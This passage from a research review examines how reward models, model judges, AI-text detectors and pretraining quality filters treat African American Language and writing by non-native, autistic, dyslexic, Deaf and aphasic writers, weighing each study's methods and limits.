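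The model may still understand AAL as well as it did after pretraining, but it learns to write less of it. The pretraining corpus can also affect the reward model, because developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models.

### Seventeen reward models

Mire, Aysola and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Rejected Dialects* (2025). They started with RewardBench, a standard test set in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer, and removed items containing computer code, which left 1,843. Software then translated the prompts and both answers into AAL, first applying ten grammar rules, such as leaving out *is*, and then respelling words to suggest pronunciation.

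AAL speakers had checked both tools in earlier studies. Three speakers found each grammar rule accurate at least 91.4 percent of the time. Linguistics students who speak AAL gave the respelling tool 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

The team ran 17 reward models on both versions and counted how often each one gave the better answer the higher score. Average accuracy was 78 percent on the mainstream items and about 4 points lower on the AAL items. All 17 models did worse on the AAL items, by 1 to 7 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

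Some of the errors concern safety. One reward model correctly scored a refusal above the answer *1234* for the prompt *What is my partner's iPhone PIN?*, but scored *1234* above the refusal for the AAL version, *What my partner iPhone PIN?*. A language model trained on such scores could learn to give AAL speakers less safe answers.

This example also shows a problem with the method. The software turned the refusal into text such as "deh owner of deh device" but left *1234* unchanged, so a penalty for odd spelling could reverse the ranking without any misunderstanding of the question. In a division problem, the software likewise changed the correct answer to "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5" but left the wrong answer, *22.5*, unchanged. The accuracy test is meant to measure how well a reward model judges content in AAL, but when translation alters one answer more than the other, the test also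 measures the penalty for the altered text.

Rewording text without changing its dialect can reduce accuracy by as much. Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase RewardBench items and tested a reward model that they had trained in the usual way. Its accuracy fell by about 5 points on ordinary chat and on reasoning, 7 on harder chat and 12 on safety. These figures come from one reward model and a somewhat different set of items, so they are only a rough benchmark. Still, given these figures, a drop of 4 points could reflect a general sensitivity to wording rather than anything specific to AAL.

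### Scores for the same text in two dialects

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores for the two versions of each text directly. They report the gap as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by a standard deviation. Positive numbers in the table mean that the mainstream versions scored higher on average.

| Texts compared | Range of d across 17 models | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|
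| Answers translated by software | 0.44 to 1.03 | 17 favored mainstream English |
| Human-written pairs, without a prompt | −0.65 to 0.34 | 6 favored mainstream English, 9 favored AAL |
| Translated and original answers to an AAL prompt | 0.34 to 0.85 | 17 favored mainstream English |
| Translated and original answers to a mainstream prompt | 0.39 to 0.96 | 17 favored mainstream English |

The first row shows a substantial penalty. A d of 0.44 means that the mainstream version scored higher in about 67 percent of pairs, and a d of 1.03 means about 85 percent. These figures assume that d is based on the standard deviation of the score differences within pairs, as is usual in a paired test, and that those differences follow a bell curve.

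The models did not generally penalize AAL in the second set of texts, which people had written. This set had 2,365 pairs, mostly AAL tweets that people had rewritten in mainstream English. More models favored AAL than favored mainstream English, though many of the gaps were tiny. The team also correlated each text's reward with its AAL score from the word-counting dialect classifier. Texts with higher AAL scores tended to get lower rewards from nine of the 17 models and higher rewards from the other eight.

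Neither set is ideal. Tweets are unlike a chatbot's answers, and the reward models scored them without the prompt they normally receive. The three models that most favored AAL were trained with direct preference optimization, which uses no separate scoring model. Their score measures how much training raised the probability of a text, and it is unclear what that means without a prompt.

The translated answers have the right form but contain spellings that few people would use. One definition of identity theft includes "date of buth" and "lans of credit". The dialect classifier gave the better answers an average AAL score of 0.06 before translation and 0.10 after, compared with 0.39 for the human-written AAL texts. The classifier would not detect much of the added grammar, but the low score is another sign that the translations differ from the AAL people post online. The test shows that reward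 models penalize this software's output, but it doesn't show how much of that penalty would apply to an AAL speaker's own writing. Nobody has yet run the test with human-written AAL answers to real prompts, which Mire and colleagues recommend as the next step.

The last two rows of the table concern replies. All 17 reward models favored mainstream English answers to AAL prompts, so none would encourage a chatbot to match an AAL user's dialect. For 13 of them, the preference was slightly weaker after an AAL prompt than after a mainstream English one. The AAL answers were again the software's translations.

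Language models without a reward model also tend to favor mainstream English, though less consistently. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) measured how well six of them predicted continuations in AAL and in mainstream English. Even after an AAL passage, all six had lower perplexity on the mainstream continuation. When the models had to choose between the two, Phi-4 chose mainstream English 59.9 percent of the time, Gemma-3 chose AAL 63.4 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 was close to even.

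Mire and colleagues suggest that reward models handle AAL poorly partly because their training data contains little of it. They found average AAL scores of only 0.05 to 0.08 in samples of the public preference data used to train 13 of the models. This fits the explanation but does not test it, since they did not train a reward model on more AAL.

### When only the question is in dialect

Yang found much weaker effects in August 2026. Yang tested ten reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on the same reasoning problems that had produced the loss gap described earlier. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once after the mainstream version of the problem and once after the AAL version.

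Eight of the ten models had a significant gap, but the effects were small, and their direction depended on the task. On average, algorithm problems scored higher in mainstream English, while logic and planning problems scored higher in AAL. Math showed no significant difference. Across the tasks, d never exceeded 0.25 in either direction. Further training could also reverse a preference. One of Ai2's reward models favored mainstream English when built on a basic Llama model, but favored AAL when built on a version trained to follow instructions.

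The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Mire and colleagues changed the dialect of the answer, which is the text that later training encourages or discourages, while Yang changed only the dialect of the question. The Bradley-Terry formula compares two answers to the same prompt. If an AAL question lowers every answer's score by 0.3, the gap between any two answers stays the same, and so does the winner. The score gaps Yang found would matter for training only if the question's dialect affected some answers more than others. The experiment did not test this, because it scored only one answer per problem.

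The texts also differed. Yang's problems came from an existing benchmark in fairly formal language, without the heavy respelling that Mire and colleagues' software added. This probably explains much of the difference in findings, since the human-written pairs in *Rejected Dialects* also gave mixed results, even though the scored text itself was in AAL. Together, the studies are good evidence that reward models react to dialect, but weak evidence that they consistently penalize AAL as people write it.

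Yang also scored single words and word fragments as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Those found only in the dialect texts, such as *wanna* and *lil*, scored higher on average than those found only in the mainstream texts, such as *Calculate* and *regardless*. So these reward models do not penalize dialect words in every context. But the words are not matched for meaning, and *Calculate* would be an odd answer in any dialect.

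### Language models as judges

Developers also use ordinary language models as judges, instructing them to grade an answer or choose between two. These judgments can replace human preferences in training. A language model similarly graded web pages for FineWeb-Edu's quality filter, so a judge's bias could affect a model's training data as well as its output.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model on 2,019 AAL tweets and their mainstream rewrites. Each model rated the texts on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When given one tweet at a time, all three rated the AAL versions less favorably on nearly every trait. The gap was among the largest for how articulate the text seemed (d between 0.59 and 0.69) and negligible for determination.

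Showing the two versions side by side generally widened the gaps. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes grew by 52 percent on average. This matters because preference data consists of such comparisons. However, the increase was not consistent across other versions of Llama, so it may not be a general property of side-by-side judging.

Stating the dialect in the prompt also widened the side-by-side gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model. Sap and colleagues' crowd workers instead became more lenient when told the dialect, perhaps because their instructions also explained which words are harmless in AAL.

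The same 2,019 pairs made up most of the human-written set on which reward models gave mixed results. A language model can therefore rate a tweet as less articulate while a reward model scores it higher. Ratings of a writer's apparent traits can't reliably replace tests of the scores that developers use in training.

### Judging answers in British dialects and AAL

In *The Hrunting of AI*, Li and de Wynter (2026) tested whether model judges agree with dialect speakers. They rewrote 1,000 prompts in AAL and three British dialects: Yorkshire, Geordie (from around Newcastle) and Cornish English. Four language models answered in each dialect. Three native speakers then checked every answer against six criteria, including whether it was in the right dialect and whether it made sense, and five models judged the answers by the same criteria.

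| Dialect | Answers that speakers approved | Agreement among speakers (1 is perfect) | Judges' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL | 92% | 0.98 | 84% |
| Yorkshire | 97% | 0.96 | 80% |
| Geordie | 61% | 0.67 | 60% |
| Cornish | 40% | 0.51 | 56% |

Judges did best on the dialects whose speakers agreed most with one another. Li and de Wynter think this is partly because smaller dialects have less text online and fewer shared conventions, which gives both annotators and models less evidence to judge by. Training one of the judges on the speakers' labels raised its accuracy on Cornish from 55 to 70 percent but did not help with Geordie.

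The high accuracy for AAL and Yorkshire is weak evidence of good judgment because speakers approved nearly all the answers in those dialects. A judge that approved everything would be right about 92 percent of the time in AAL and 97 percent in Yorkshire, if it saw equal numbers of answers from each model. The judges tested were less accurate than that on average, which means they rejected many answers that speakers considered good.

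The study cannot show whether judges penalize dialect, because it has no comparison with mainstream English. Its criteria also require answers to be in dialect, whereas a typical instruction to a judge does not mention dialect. It does show that the models could write acceptable AAL when told to. When speakers rejected an answer that was meant to be in AAL, they usually complained that it was not in AAL.

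### Non-native writing and typing errors

There is less evidence on other nonstandard writing, and the findings are mixed. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), six models rated texts by learners of Japanese lower than texts by native writers, without being told who had written them. Native Japanese raters did the same. Both marked learners down most for fluency, which may be accurate, but they also rated them lower for warmth, which has no obvious connection with grammatical mistakes.

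Results from English essay scoring are different. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes an earlier test by Liu, Qi and Lu on 880 essays by Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers. A version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task graded all four groups more leniently than human examiners had. The test included no native writers, so it cannot show whether learners were at a disadvantage. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports that a model's scoring errors for non-native writers increased when it correctly identified them as non-native.

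One possible explanation is that judges favor text they can easily predict. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges prefer answers with low perplexity, and several studies in which judges gave lower scores to languages with little training data. If the same holds within English, AAL would be at a disadvantage, since it is harder for models to predict. But familiarity alone evidently does not determine scores, because *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found nearly the opposite across languages. When eight judges and reward models scored identical content in different languages, Hindi and Hebrew scored near the top, and the reward models gave English the lowest average score.

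Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on altered RewardBench items. One alteration replaced a letter with its neighbor on the keyboard in 30 percent of words, so that *ocean* became *pcean*. Natural alterations, which include these typos as well as paraphrases and speech recognition errors, often caused large drops in accuracy. But the software put errors in both answers, so the test measures whether errors make the ranking less accurate, not whether a misspelled answer loses to a correctly spelled one. Random typos also differ from dyslexic spelling, which often follows the sound of a word, so the test doesn't measure how reward models treat dyslexic writers.

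### Which dialect AAL speakers want from a chatbot

A preference for mainstream answers might reflect what users want, including users who speak AAL. For *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) recruited university students who had grown up around AAL and used it often. Three language models translated a chatbot's side of 100 conversations into AAL at three strengths, and 12 students rated the results alongside the mainstream originals.

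The mainstream chatbot got the best ratings on every characteristic, with especially large leads in trustworthiness and fit for its role. Ratings generally fell as the amount of AAL increased. The version with the most AAL averaged more than three respellings per turn, which the team thinks made it seem exaggerated and offensive. Students also said that most of the models sounded like a young man, although the instructions called for a middle-aged woman.

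The preference changed when eight students rated spoken versions. They rated an African American voice reading mainstream English higher than a standard American voice reading the same words. When the African American voice used a little AAL, they still rated it higher than the standard voice for warmth, similarity to themselves and willingness to engage. These students evidently did not object to every sign of a Black speaker in a chatbot.

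The study gives limited support for using mainstream English as the default in a text chatbot. There were few students, all from one university, and they read or listened to prepared conversations instead of having their own. They also rated a model's imitation of AAL, much as the reward models in *Rejected Dialects* scored software's imitation of it. A better imitation might have received higher ratings. Finch and colleagues add that people may expect mainstream English from chatbots because they have rarely encountered anything else.

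The students' ratings do not justify giving AAL speakers less accurate or less safe answers. Someone who asks a question in AAL may be happy with a reply in mainstream English and still need the chatbot to refuse to guess a partner's PIN. The ratings also do not justify removing AAL from a training corpus, since a model needs training on a dialect to handle questions in it. Users should also be able to override a default of mainstream English. If a novelist asks for dialogue in AAL, a reward model that scores every AAL answer lower would make the language model less likely to write what the novelist requested.

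## The evidence on autistic, dyslexic, Deaf and non-native writers

No published test appears to run a pretraining quality filter or a reward model over text by autistic, dyslexic, Deaf or otherwise disabled writers. The nearest work on reward models, *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), includes autistic and deaf people among its groups, but it tests opinions and stereotypes about them, not their writing. Such a test could use the PERSUADE 2.0 corpus, which, according to *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024), holds over 25,000 essays by American students and records which students have a disability and which are learning English.

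Most of the evidence comes from AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote a text. This evidence is indirect, because a detector can wrongly flag predictable prose as machine-written while a quality filter can wrongly accept the same prose as good.

### Non-native writers

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by non-native writers and 88 essays by American eighth graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the TOEFL essays and 5 percent of the eighth graders' essays as AI-generated. A filter with these error rates would keep 39 percent of the TOEFL essays and 95 percent of the eighth graders' essays, a retention ratio of 0.41.

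All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, which had lower perplexity than the rest. To test whether plain vocabulary was the cause, the team had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The share flagged as AI-written fell to 12 percent, even though an AI had now edited the essays. Simplifying the words in the eighth graders' essays raised the share flagged to 57 percent.

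The rewriting experiment is stronger evidence than the original comparison, because the latter compared exam essays from a Chinese forum with American schoolwork on other subjects. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) uses 1,882 Russian texts to argue that the conditions in which people write can confound detection. Liang and colleagues also note that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already an old model in 2023.

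Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, replied that its product had no statistically significant bias against English learners. It did find a difference for texts shorter than the detector's 300-word minimum.

Later independent tests found smaller gaps. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 detectors on student essays. Most flagged English learners' essays more often than native speakers', but Pindrop, the company behind the study, describes the effect as usually small.

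*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) also compared students with and without a disability. The table gives its recall figures for four detectors. The paper does not define recall precisely, but the figures most likely show how often each detector recognized human-written essays as human.

| Detector | English learners | Other students | Students with a disability | Students without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
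| Desklib | 77% | 85% | 81% | 84% |
| E5-small | 20% | 24% | 19% | 37% |
| Radar | 63% | 65% | 65% | 66% |
| ZipPy | 17% | 23% | 26% | 15% |

All four detectors did worse on learners' essays, by 2 to 8 percentage points. On disabled students' essays, E5-small did much worse and ZipPy did better, but both misjudged most human essays anyway. The disability category also doesn't separate students with dyslexia from those who use wheelchairs.

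In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) avoided comparing different writers by running 13 AI-text detectors on 135,389 academic documents by non-native authors, before and after a native speaker edited them. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents. On unedited documents from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0 percent for the detector Binoculars to 100 percent for one of the simplest methods. Editing lowered the rate from 16.7 to 7.6 percent for MAGE but raised it from 25.2 to 31.6 percent for Fast-DetectGPT.

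Editing a learner's English can make it look more or less like a machine's, depending on what the edit changes. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, found that correcting only the grammar of non-native essays raised their AI scores by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing mistakes makes text easier to predict. Liang and colleagues' rewriting lowered AI scores because it made the vocabulary richer, which makes text harder to predict.

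These results fit the theory that perplexity filters favor learners' plain vocabulary but penalize their uncorrected mistakes. The net effect probably depends on how many mistakes remain. Vocabulary and mistakes may both have little effect on a classifier's scores, as the weak relationship between the GPT-3-style filter's scores and TOEFL grades suggests. Filters therefore seem unlikely to penalize non-native writers heavily as a group, but they could still remove pages by writers who make frequent mistakes.

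Reward models could be different, because they learn from examples of judgments, and few of those examples may involve English learners. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested software that graded middle school students' science answers. It found no bias against English learners when the training data included about 1,000 or 30,000 of their answers, but possible bias with only about 200. A scorer can also guess a writer's background without being told. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, GPT-4o was right 75 to 87 percent of the time when it made a guess about whether an essay's author was a native speaker.

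### Autistic writers

Some autistic people report that teachers and colleagues have mistaken their writing for a chatbot's. One student whose professor had accused her of using one described her own style as "formulaic". *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) tested whether a detector makes the same mistake.

The researchers collected 59,947 Reddit posts, one per author, from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums with similar personal stories and requests for advice. They left out posts from the general forums that mentioned autism or came from people who also posted in the autism forums. They also tried to remove posts by relatives of autistic people. OpenAI released the detector in 2019 to recognize GPT-2 output.

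| Posts tested | Flagged, autism forums | Flagged, general forums | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 59,947 posts | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.25 |
| 33,216 longer posts, cut to 300 words | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.50 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of an AI verdict in the two groups after adjusting for perplexity, word length, sentence length, variation in sentence length and whether the post predates 2020. The first row also adjusts for post length, because the detector flagged short posts more often and the autism forums had shorter posts. Cutting every post to 300 words did not remove the gap.

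Perplexity does not explain the gap either. It was nearly equal in the two groups and, if anything, slightly higher in the autism forums, which should have made the detector less likely to label those posts as AI-written. The study did not identify what else the detector was reacting to.

The difference between posts in the autism forums and the general forums may come from their topics. Chambers and Kelley did not match the posts by topic, and people in autism forums presumably write more about diagnosis and sensory overload. The labels are also uncertain, since some people in the autism forums are not autistic and some in the general forums are. Chambers and Kelley suspect that this mixing hides part of a larger difference. They would be right if mislabelled authors were the only problem, but a difference in topic could create a gap even if autistic people wrote in the same style as everyone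 else.

Some of the newer posts may be machine-written, and the detector, which was designed to spot GPT-2 text, would probably miss many of them. How often it flags text also depends heavily on the kind of text. What appears to be the same detector flagged 93 percent of the pre-ChatGPT academic documents in Park and colleagues' test, but less than 2 percent of these Reddit posts. The results may therefore not carry over to school essays or newer detectors.

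Used as a filter on these posts, this detector would remove almost nothing from either group, with a retention ratio of about 0.995. The perplexity result is more relevant to quality filters. If the two groups' posts are about equally predictable, a perplexity filter should keep them at similar rates. But the share of posts that pass a strict cutoff depends on the spread of scores as well as the average, and Chambers and Kelley did not measure perplexity with a filter's Wikipedia-trained model.

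It is also unclear from descriptions of autistic language how a quality filter would treat it. Diagnostic manuals use words such as "formal", "repetitive" and "pedantic", mostly about children's speech, while other research describes unusual phrasing and invented words. Repetition would lower perplexity and invented words would raise it. A classifier for educational value might favor a long, exact explanation of a subject such as train signalling. On present evidence, a quality filter could wrongly favor autistic writers, wrongly exclude them, or do neither.

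### How models rewrite autistic communication

Developers who rewrite low-scoring pages instead of removing them could still change an autistic person's text. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to rewrite 2,120 Reddit sentences twice, once as an autistic person addressing other autistic people and once as a neurotypical (non-autistic) person addressing other neurotypical people. The paper calls the originals autistic discourse, but they come from a dataset about ableism, and some are insults aimed at autistic people. It is not known whether the Reddit writers were autistic.

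Three models mostly failed to produce usable rewrites. The other seven produced 13,274 valid pairs. The autistic versions shared slightly fewer words with the originals than the comparison versions did, a difference of 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both versions preserved the meaning about equally well, and both were more positive in tone than the originals by nearly the same amount.

Some models did much worse than these averages suggest. Mistral NeMo printed the heading "Rewritten Sentence:" with nothing after it for the autistic version, but paraphrased the same sentences normally for the neurotypical version. If the average included those blanks, a gap of about 0.13 in this model alone would account for the entire difference of 0.019. Gemma 3 and one version of DeepSeek-R1 often described the task instead of doing it. The prompts' instruction to save the results as a spreadsheet may have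 caused some of this.

Rizvi and colleagues blame safety training, but they did not compare models before and after it. All ten models were also fairly small, with at most 20 billion parameters. And because the prompt named the persona, the experiment tests how the models represent autistic writing more than how they treat text written by an autistic person. A developer's rewriting prompt would not normally mention autism.

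In a smaller comparison in the paper, two autistic adults and the models each explained whether 15 disputed sentences were ableist. DeepSeek-R1 classed one of them, an affectionate anecdote about a mother who kept denying the writer's autism, as ableist. A filter that relied on such judgments could remove autistic people's accounts of their own lives, though 15 sentences are far too few to estimate how often.

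### AI-text detectors as training filters

The detector studies would apply directly to training data if developers used detectors to remove pages they suspect are machine-written. No developer of a large general web corpus appears to have reported doing this, but many publish little about their methods.

Model developers have a growing reason to consider using AI-text detectors on their training data. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 24 percent of crawlable web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share was rising by about 8 percentage points a year. Training repeatedly on such text can make a model's output less varied. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) used a detector's predictions to decide how often to sample each training text, which prevented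 this loss of variety in experiments with two small models.

Pangram already sells its AI detector for filtering data. The sample code in its *AI detection for ML & data teams* keeps a document only if less than 30 percent of it seems to come from AI. *Code2Doc* (2025), a small dataset of explanations of computer code, used rules that looked for stock phrases and unusually uniform formatting, and flagged 2.9 percent of the samples. Such rules could also flag the work of a person who always follows the same template.

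If the builders of a web corpus filtered it with an AI detector, their choice of detector could determine whether non-native academic writing stayed in. Binoculars would have kept almost all the older documents in Park and colleagues' test, while several other detectors would have removed nearly all of them. Visokay and colleagues correct for such errors statistically when they estimate the share of AI text on the web, but a statistical correction can't restore a page that a filter has wrongly deleted.

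Another option is to score large batches of text, as *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) does. It checks for a narrow vocabulary, a lack of rare phrases and unusually similar predictability scores from several models. Human writing can have these features too. On legal text, clinical text and computer code, a simple threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended until the team recalibrated it. They did not include learners' writing, so a batch from a forum for people practicing English would be a useful further test.

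Even a perfect detector could exclude some of these writers. A filter that targets AI-edited text will remove pages by people who wrote every sentence themselves and then had a chatbot correct the grammar. Non-native and dyslexic writers have more reason than most to do that.

### Dyslexic writers

*LaMPost* (Goodman, Buehler and colleagues, 2022) describes a writing tool for dyslexic adults and summarizes earlier research on their difficulties. Besides having trouble with spelling, grammar and punctuation, many dyslexic people find it hard to retrieve the right word, put ideas in order, be concise or strike the intended tone. They also often make "real-word" errors, such as *hear* for *here*, which ordinary spell-checkers tend to miss.

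The effect of these errors would depend on the filter. A perplexity model would probably assign *hear* a low probability in *come over hear*. The same error would barely change the score from a classifier that mainly counts single words, because *hear* and *here* are both common. *Definately* could affect both kinds of filter, though a classifier may have no strong weight for a spelling that was rare in its training data.

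The size of the effect depends on how many errors remain. If one token in fifty is a thousand times less probable than the correct one, and nothing else changes, the page's perplexity rises by 15 percent. At one token in ten, perplexity doubles. The filter might therefore have little effect on a lightly misspelled page, particularly if the cutoff is lenient.

Trouble ordering ideas could matter more with FineWeb-Edu's filter, which requires coherence. A grading model might mark down a knowledgeable post about engine repair because its steps are out of order. No one has tested whether this would happen more often to dyslexic writers.

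Perplexity filters probably penalize dyslexic writing with visible errors. How much of it they remove is much less certain, because many dyslexic people use dictation, spell-checkers or help from friends before they publish. The 19 adults who tried LaMPost were especially interested in having a model rewrite passages for them. A page rewritten that way would probably pass a quality filter, but it would no longer be in the writer's own style.

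### Deaf writers

American Sign Language (ASL) has its own grammar and no standard written form in everyday use. It usually marks time with a separate sign, such as "yesterday", instead of changing the verb. A signer who is less fluent in English may therefore write *Yesterday I go store*, without the past tense, the preposition or the article.

Non-native writers are the best available comparison for Deaf writers, because many Deaf signers also learned English as a second language. In Smirnov's experiment, correcting learners' grammar made their text more predictable, so missing articles and verb endings should raise a page's perplexity and lower its score under a perplexity filter. AAL speakers can also leave out forms of *be*, but they follow different rules and usually do so alongside other features, so the tests on AAL do not show how a filter would treat a Deaf writer.

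Quality filters therefore probably penalize writing with strong ASL influence, but no one has measured how much. Hearing learners have different first languages, and a classifier may respond more to a page's subject than to a missing "a" or "the".

Formatting rules could exclude some pages regardless of grammar. Teachers of ASL often represent signs with English words in capitals, as in *YESTERDAY STORE I GO*. Ai2 filters out pages with many suspect sentences, and it counts heavily capitalized sentences as suspect. This rule might drop a Deaf teacher's lesson even if the explanations around the examples are in standard English.

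### Aphasia and communication aids

Some people with aphasia write mainly nouns and verbs and leave out the small words that connect them. Others write fluent sentences with wrong or invented words. Both patterns would raise perplexity, and severe aphasia can also keep messages very short.

Simple rules, such as Ai2's minimum of five sentences, could therefore remove a page before any model scores it. A Gopher rule requires a page to contain at least two words from a list of eight that includes *the*, *of*, *and* and *to*. *Tuesday hospital wife drive* contains none of the eight, and a whole page in that style could fail. A page by a Deaf writer who leaves out some articles would almost always pass, because one use each of *and* and *to* is enough.

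Short pages with very few connecting words will fail these rules, so the prediction for severe aphasia is more secure than the predictions that depend on a learned score. But such pages may be rare on the web, and pages by people with aphasia could pass easily if the aphasia is mild or a relative edits their posts.

An AI-text detector might also flag writing by people with aphasia. Smirnov found that making a text slightly less predictable lowers its AI score, but that heavy corruption raises it again. The corrupted text was not written by people with aphasia, whose errors are less random, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a detector would classify text as human if a quality filter rejects it as too unusual.

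People who use communication aids vary more as writers. They include people with paralysis, cerebral palsy or aphasia, and autistic people who do not speak. Some choose symbols that a device turns into words, so their messages can be short and lack connecting words. Others type full sentences with their eyes. Goodman and colleagues mention a system that uses a language model to expand abbreviations to save these writers keystrokes.

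The aid could therefore change how a filter scores the text. Messages built from a few symbols are likely to score badly or fail the length rules. Sentences completed by a language model are likely to be predictable, so they should pass a perplexity filter more easily, but an AI-text detector could wrongly flag them. There is no reason to expect a quality filter to score text too high or too low because a novelist typed every letter by eye.

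## What models lose when this writing is removed

A tenant asks a chatbot for help and writes, *I been told my landlord the heat don't work*. In AAL, this means she told him a long time ago. A model could misread it as saying the landlord told her. It could interpret the sentence correctly but misjudge the message, for instance by treating it as rude or missing that a cold apartment is urgent. Or it could get both right and still give advice that reflects other people's priorities, such as suing the landlord when she wants to stay on good terms with him.

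Tests of finished models give evidence about whether they misunderstand or misjudge nonstandard writing, mostly for African American Language (AAL). Claims about lost values rest more on argument than on experiment. A weakness in a finished model can have many causes, so finding out whether filtering is one of them requires experiments that vary the filter.

### Understanding

Yang compared how well language models solve the same reasoning problems in AAL and in mainstream American English. The problems come from ReDial, a benchmark introduced in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), for which AAL speakers rewrote about 1,200 prompts. Accuracy was 3.09 percentage points lower on the AAL versions. Adding typing errors to the mainstream version or translating it into another language lowered accuracy by only 0.04 to 1.23 points. Translation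 rewords the whole problem, so rewording alone probably doesn't explain the gap. A separate test found a gap in every model family, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The small effect of typing errors is only mildly reassuring for dyslexic writers, because the errors were random.

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) report a much larger drop in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, a study from Cornell University and Apple. They used software to convert multiple-choice questions into six dialects and found accuracy up to 20 percent lower on questions that a model had already answered correctly in mainstream English. The table shows the change for AAL in percentage points, both on those questions alone and on all questions. BoolQ consists of real search queries, and MMLU covers 57 school and professional subjects.

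| Model | BoolQ, all questions | BoolQ, first answered correctly | MMLU, all questions | MMLU, first answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | −3.6 | −14.1 | +0.1 | −15.6 |
| Mistral 7B | −2.8 | −8.1 | −1.8 | −7.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.9 | −5.0 | −2.3 | −7.7 |

Gemma 2B answered only 34 percent of the MMLU questions correctly in mainstream English, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Rewording a question can turn a lucky guess into a wrong answer or the reverse, but the restricted figure counts only the losses. The largest drop in the study, 21.6 points on this restricted measure, was for Gemma 2B on MMLU in Singaporean English, where its overall accuracy did not change. The unrestricted figures are a better guide to what users would experience, and most of them for AAL are between 0.5 and 4 points. These may be too low for real AAL, because Pan and colleagues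 cite evidence that models do worse on dialect written by people than on the software's version.

Three grammar rules caused much of the loss in accuracy: using *it* for *there* (*it's a problem with the car*), leaving out *be* before a noun (*he a doctor*) and using *y'all*. On questions where one of these rules applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45 percent of the loss, and for 64 to 85 percent in the American dialects. Dropping *the* rarely lowered accuracy. This is encouraging for language learners and Deaf writers who leave out articles, though the study did not test their writing.

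Models can also misread a writer's mood. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* asked six models to label 17,479 AAL tweets and their mainstream translations as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the two versions got different labels in 15 to 53 percent of pairs. Gemma-3, the most consistent model, still gave different labels in about 13 percent of pairs after the team excluded those in which translation might have changed the meaning.

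### Two readings of the gradient result

Yang also measured what a model would learn from each version of a problem. The gradient of a text describes how training on it would change the model's parameters, so two texts that teach the same thing should have similar gradients. On Yang's similarity scale, 1 means that both texts would change the parameters in the same direction. The AAL and mainstream versions of the same problem averaged 0.35, lower than the 0.57 average for two unrelated problems in mainstream English.

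Yang concludes that AAL is harder for models to learn from, which would give a developer with a limited budget some reason to leave it out. But the result also fits the view that AAL text teaches models something different. The gradient depends on the model's errors across the whole text, and some of its errors on AAL text are in the grammar. Correcting those errors would teach the model AAL grammar, which mainstream pages can't do.

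The gradients alone are not enough to answer this question. Deleting 15 percent of the characters from a mainstream problem gave a similarity of 0.36, almost the same as for AAL, even though damaged text presumably teaches a model very little. The unrelated problems also share the benchmark's formal style, which probably makes their gradients more alike. Yang trained no models, so the experiment does not show whether training on AAL would have closed the accuracy gap.

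### Judging people and their needs

The best-known evidence on judgment comes from *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Nature*. The experiment tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, by inserting a tweet into a sentence such as *A person who says "..." tends to be* and measuring how likely each model was to continue with words like *intelligent* or *lazy*. The prompts never mentioned race, and some of the tweets were matched pairs.

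The models associated AAL with *dirty*, *lazy* and *ignorant*, and with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7 percent of the time for AAL and 62.1 percent for mainstream English. When told the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7 percent of the time for AAL and 22.8 percent for mainstream English. These tasks are artificial, but they show that dialect alone can affect how a model judges a person.

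Larger models predicted AAL text more accurately than smaller ones, but they were also more prejudiced against its speakers. When asked directly about African Americans, most of the models gave favorable descriptions. Hofmann and colleagues call the prejudice "covert" because it appears only in response to the dialect. They also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained further on human feedback. GPT-3.5 described African Americans more favorably, but its covert prejudice was not significantly different.

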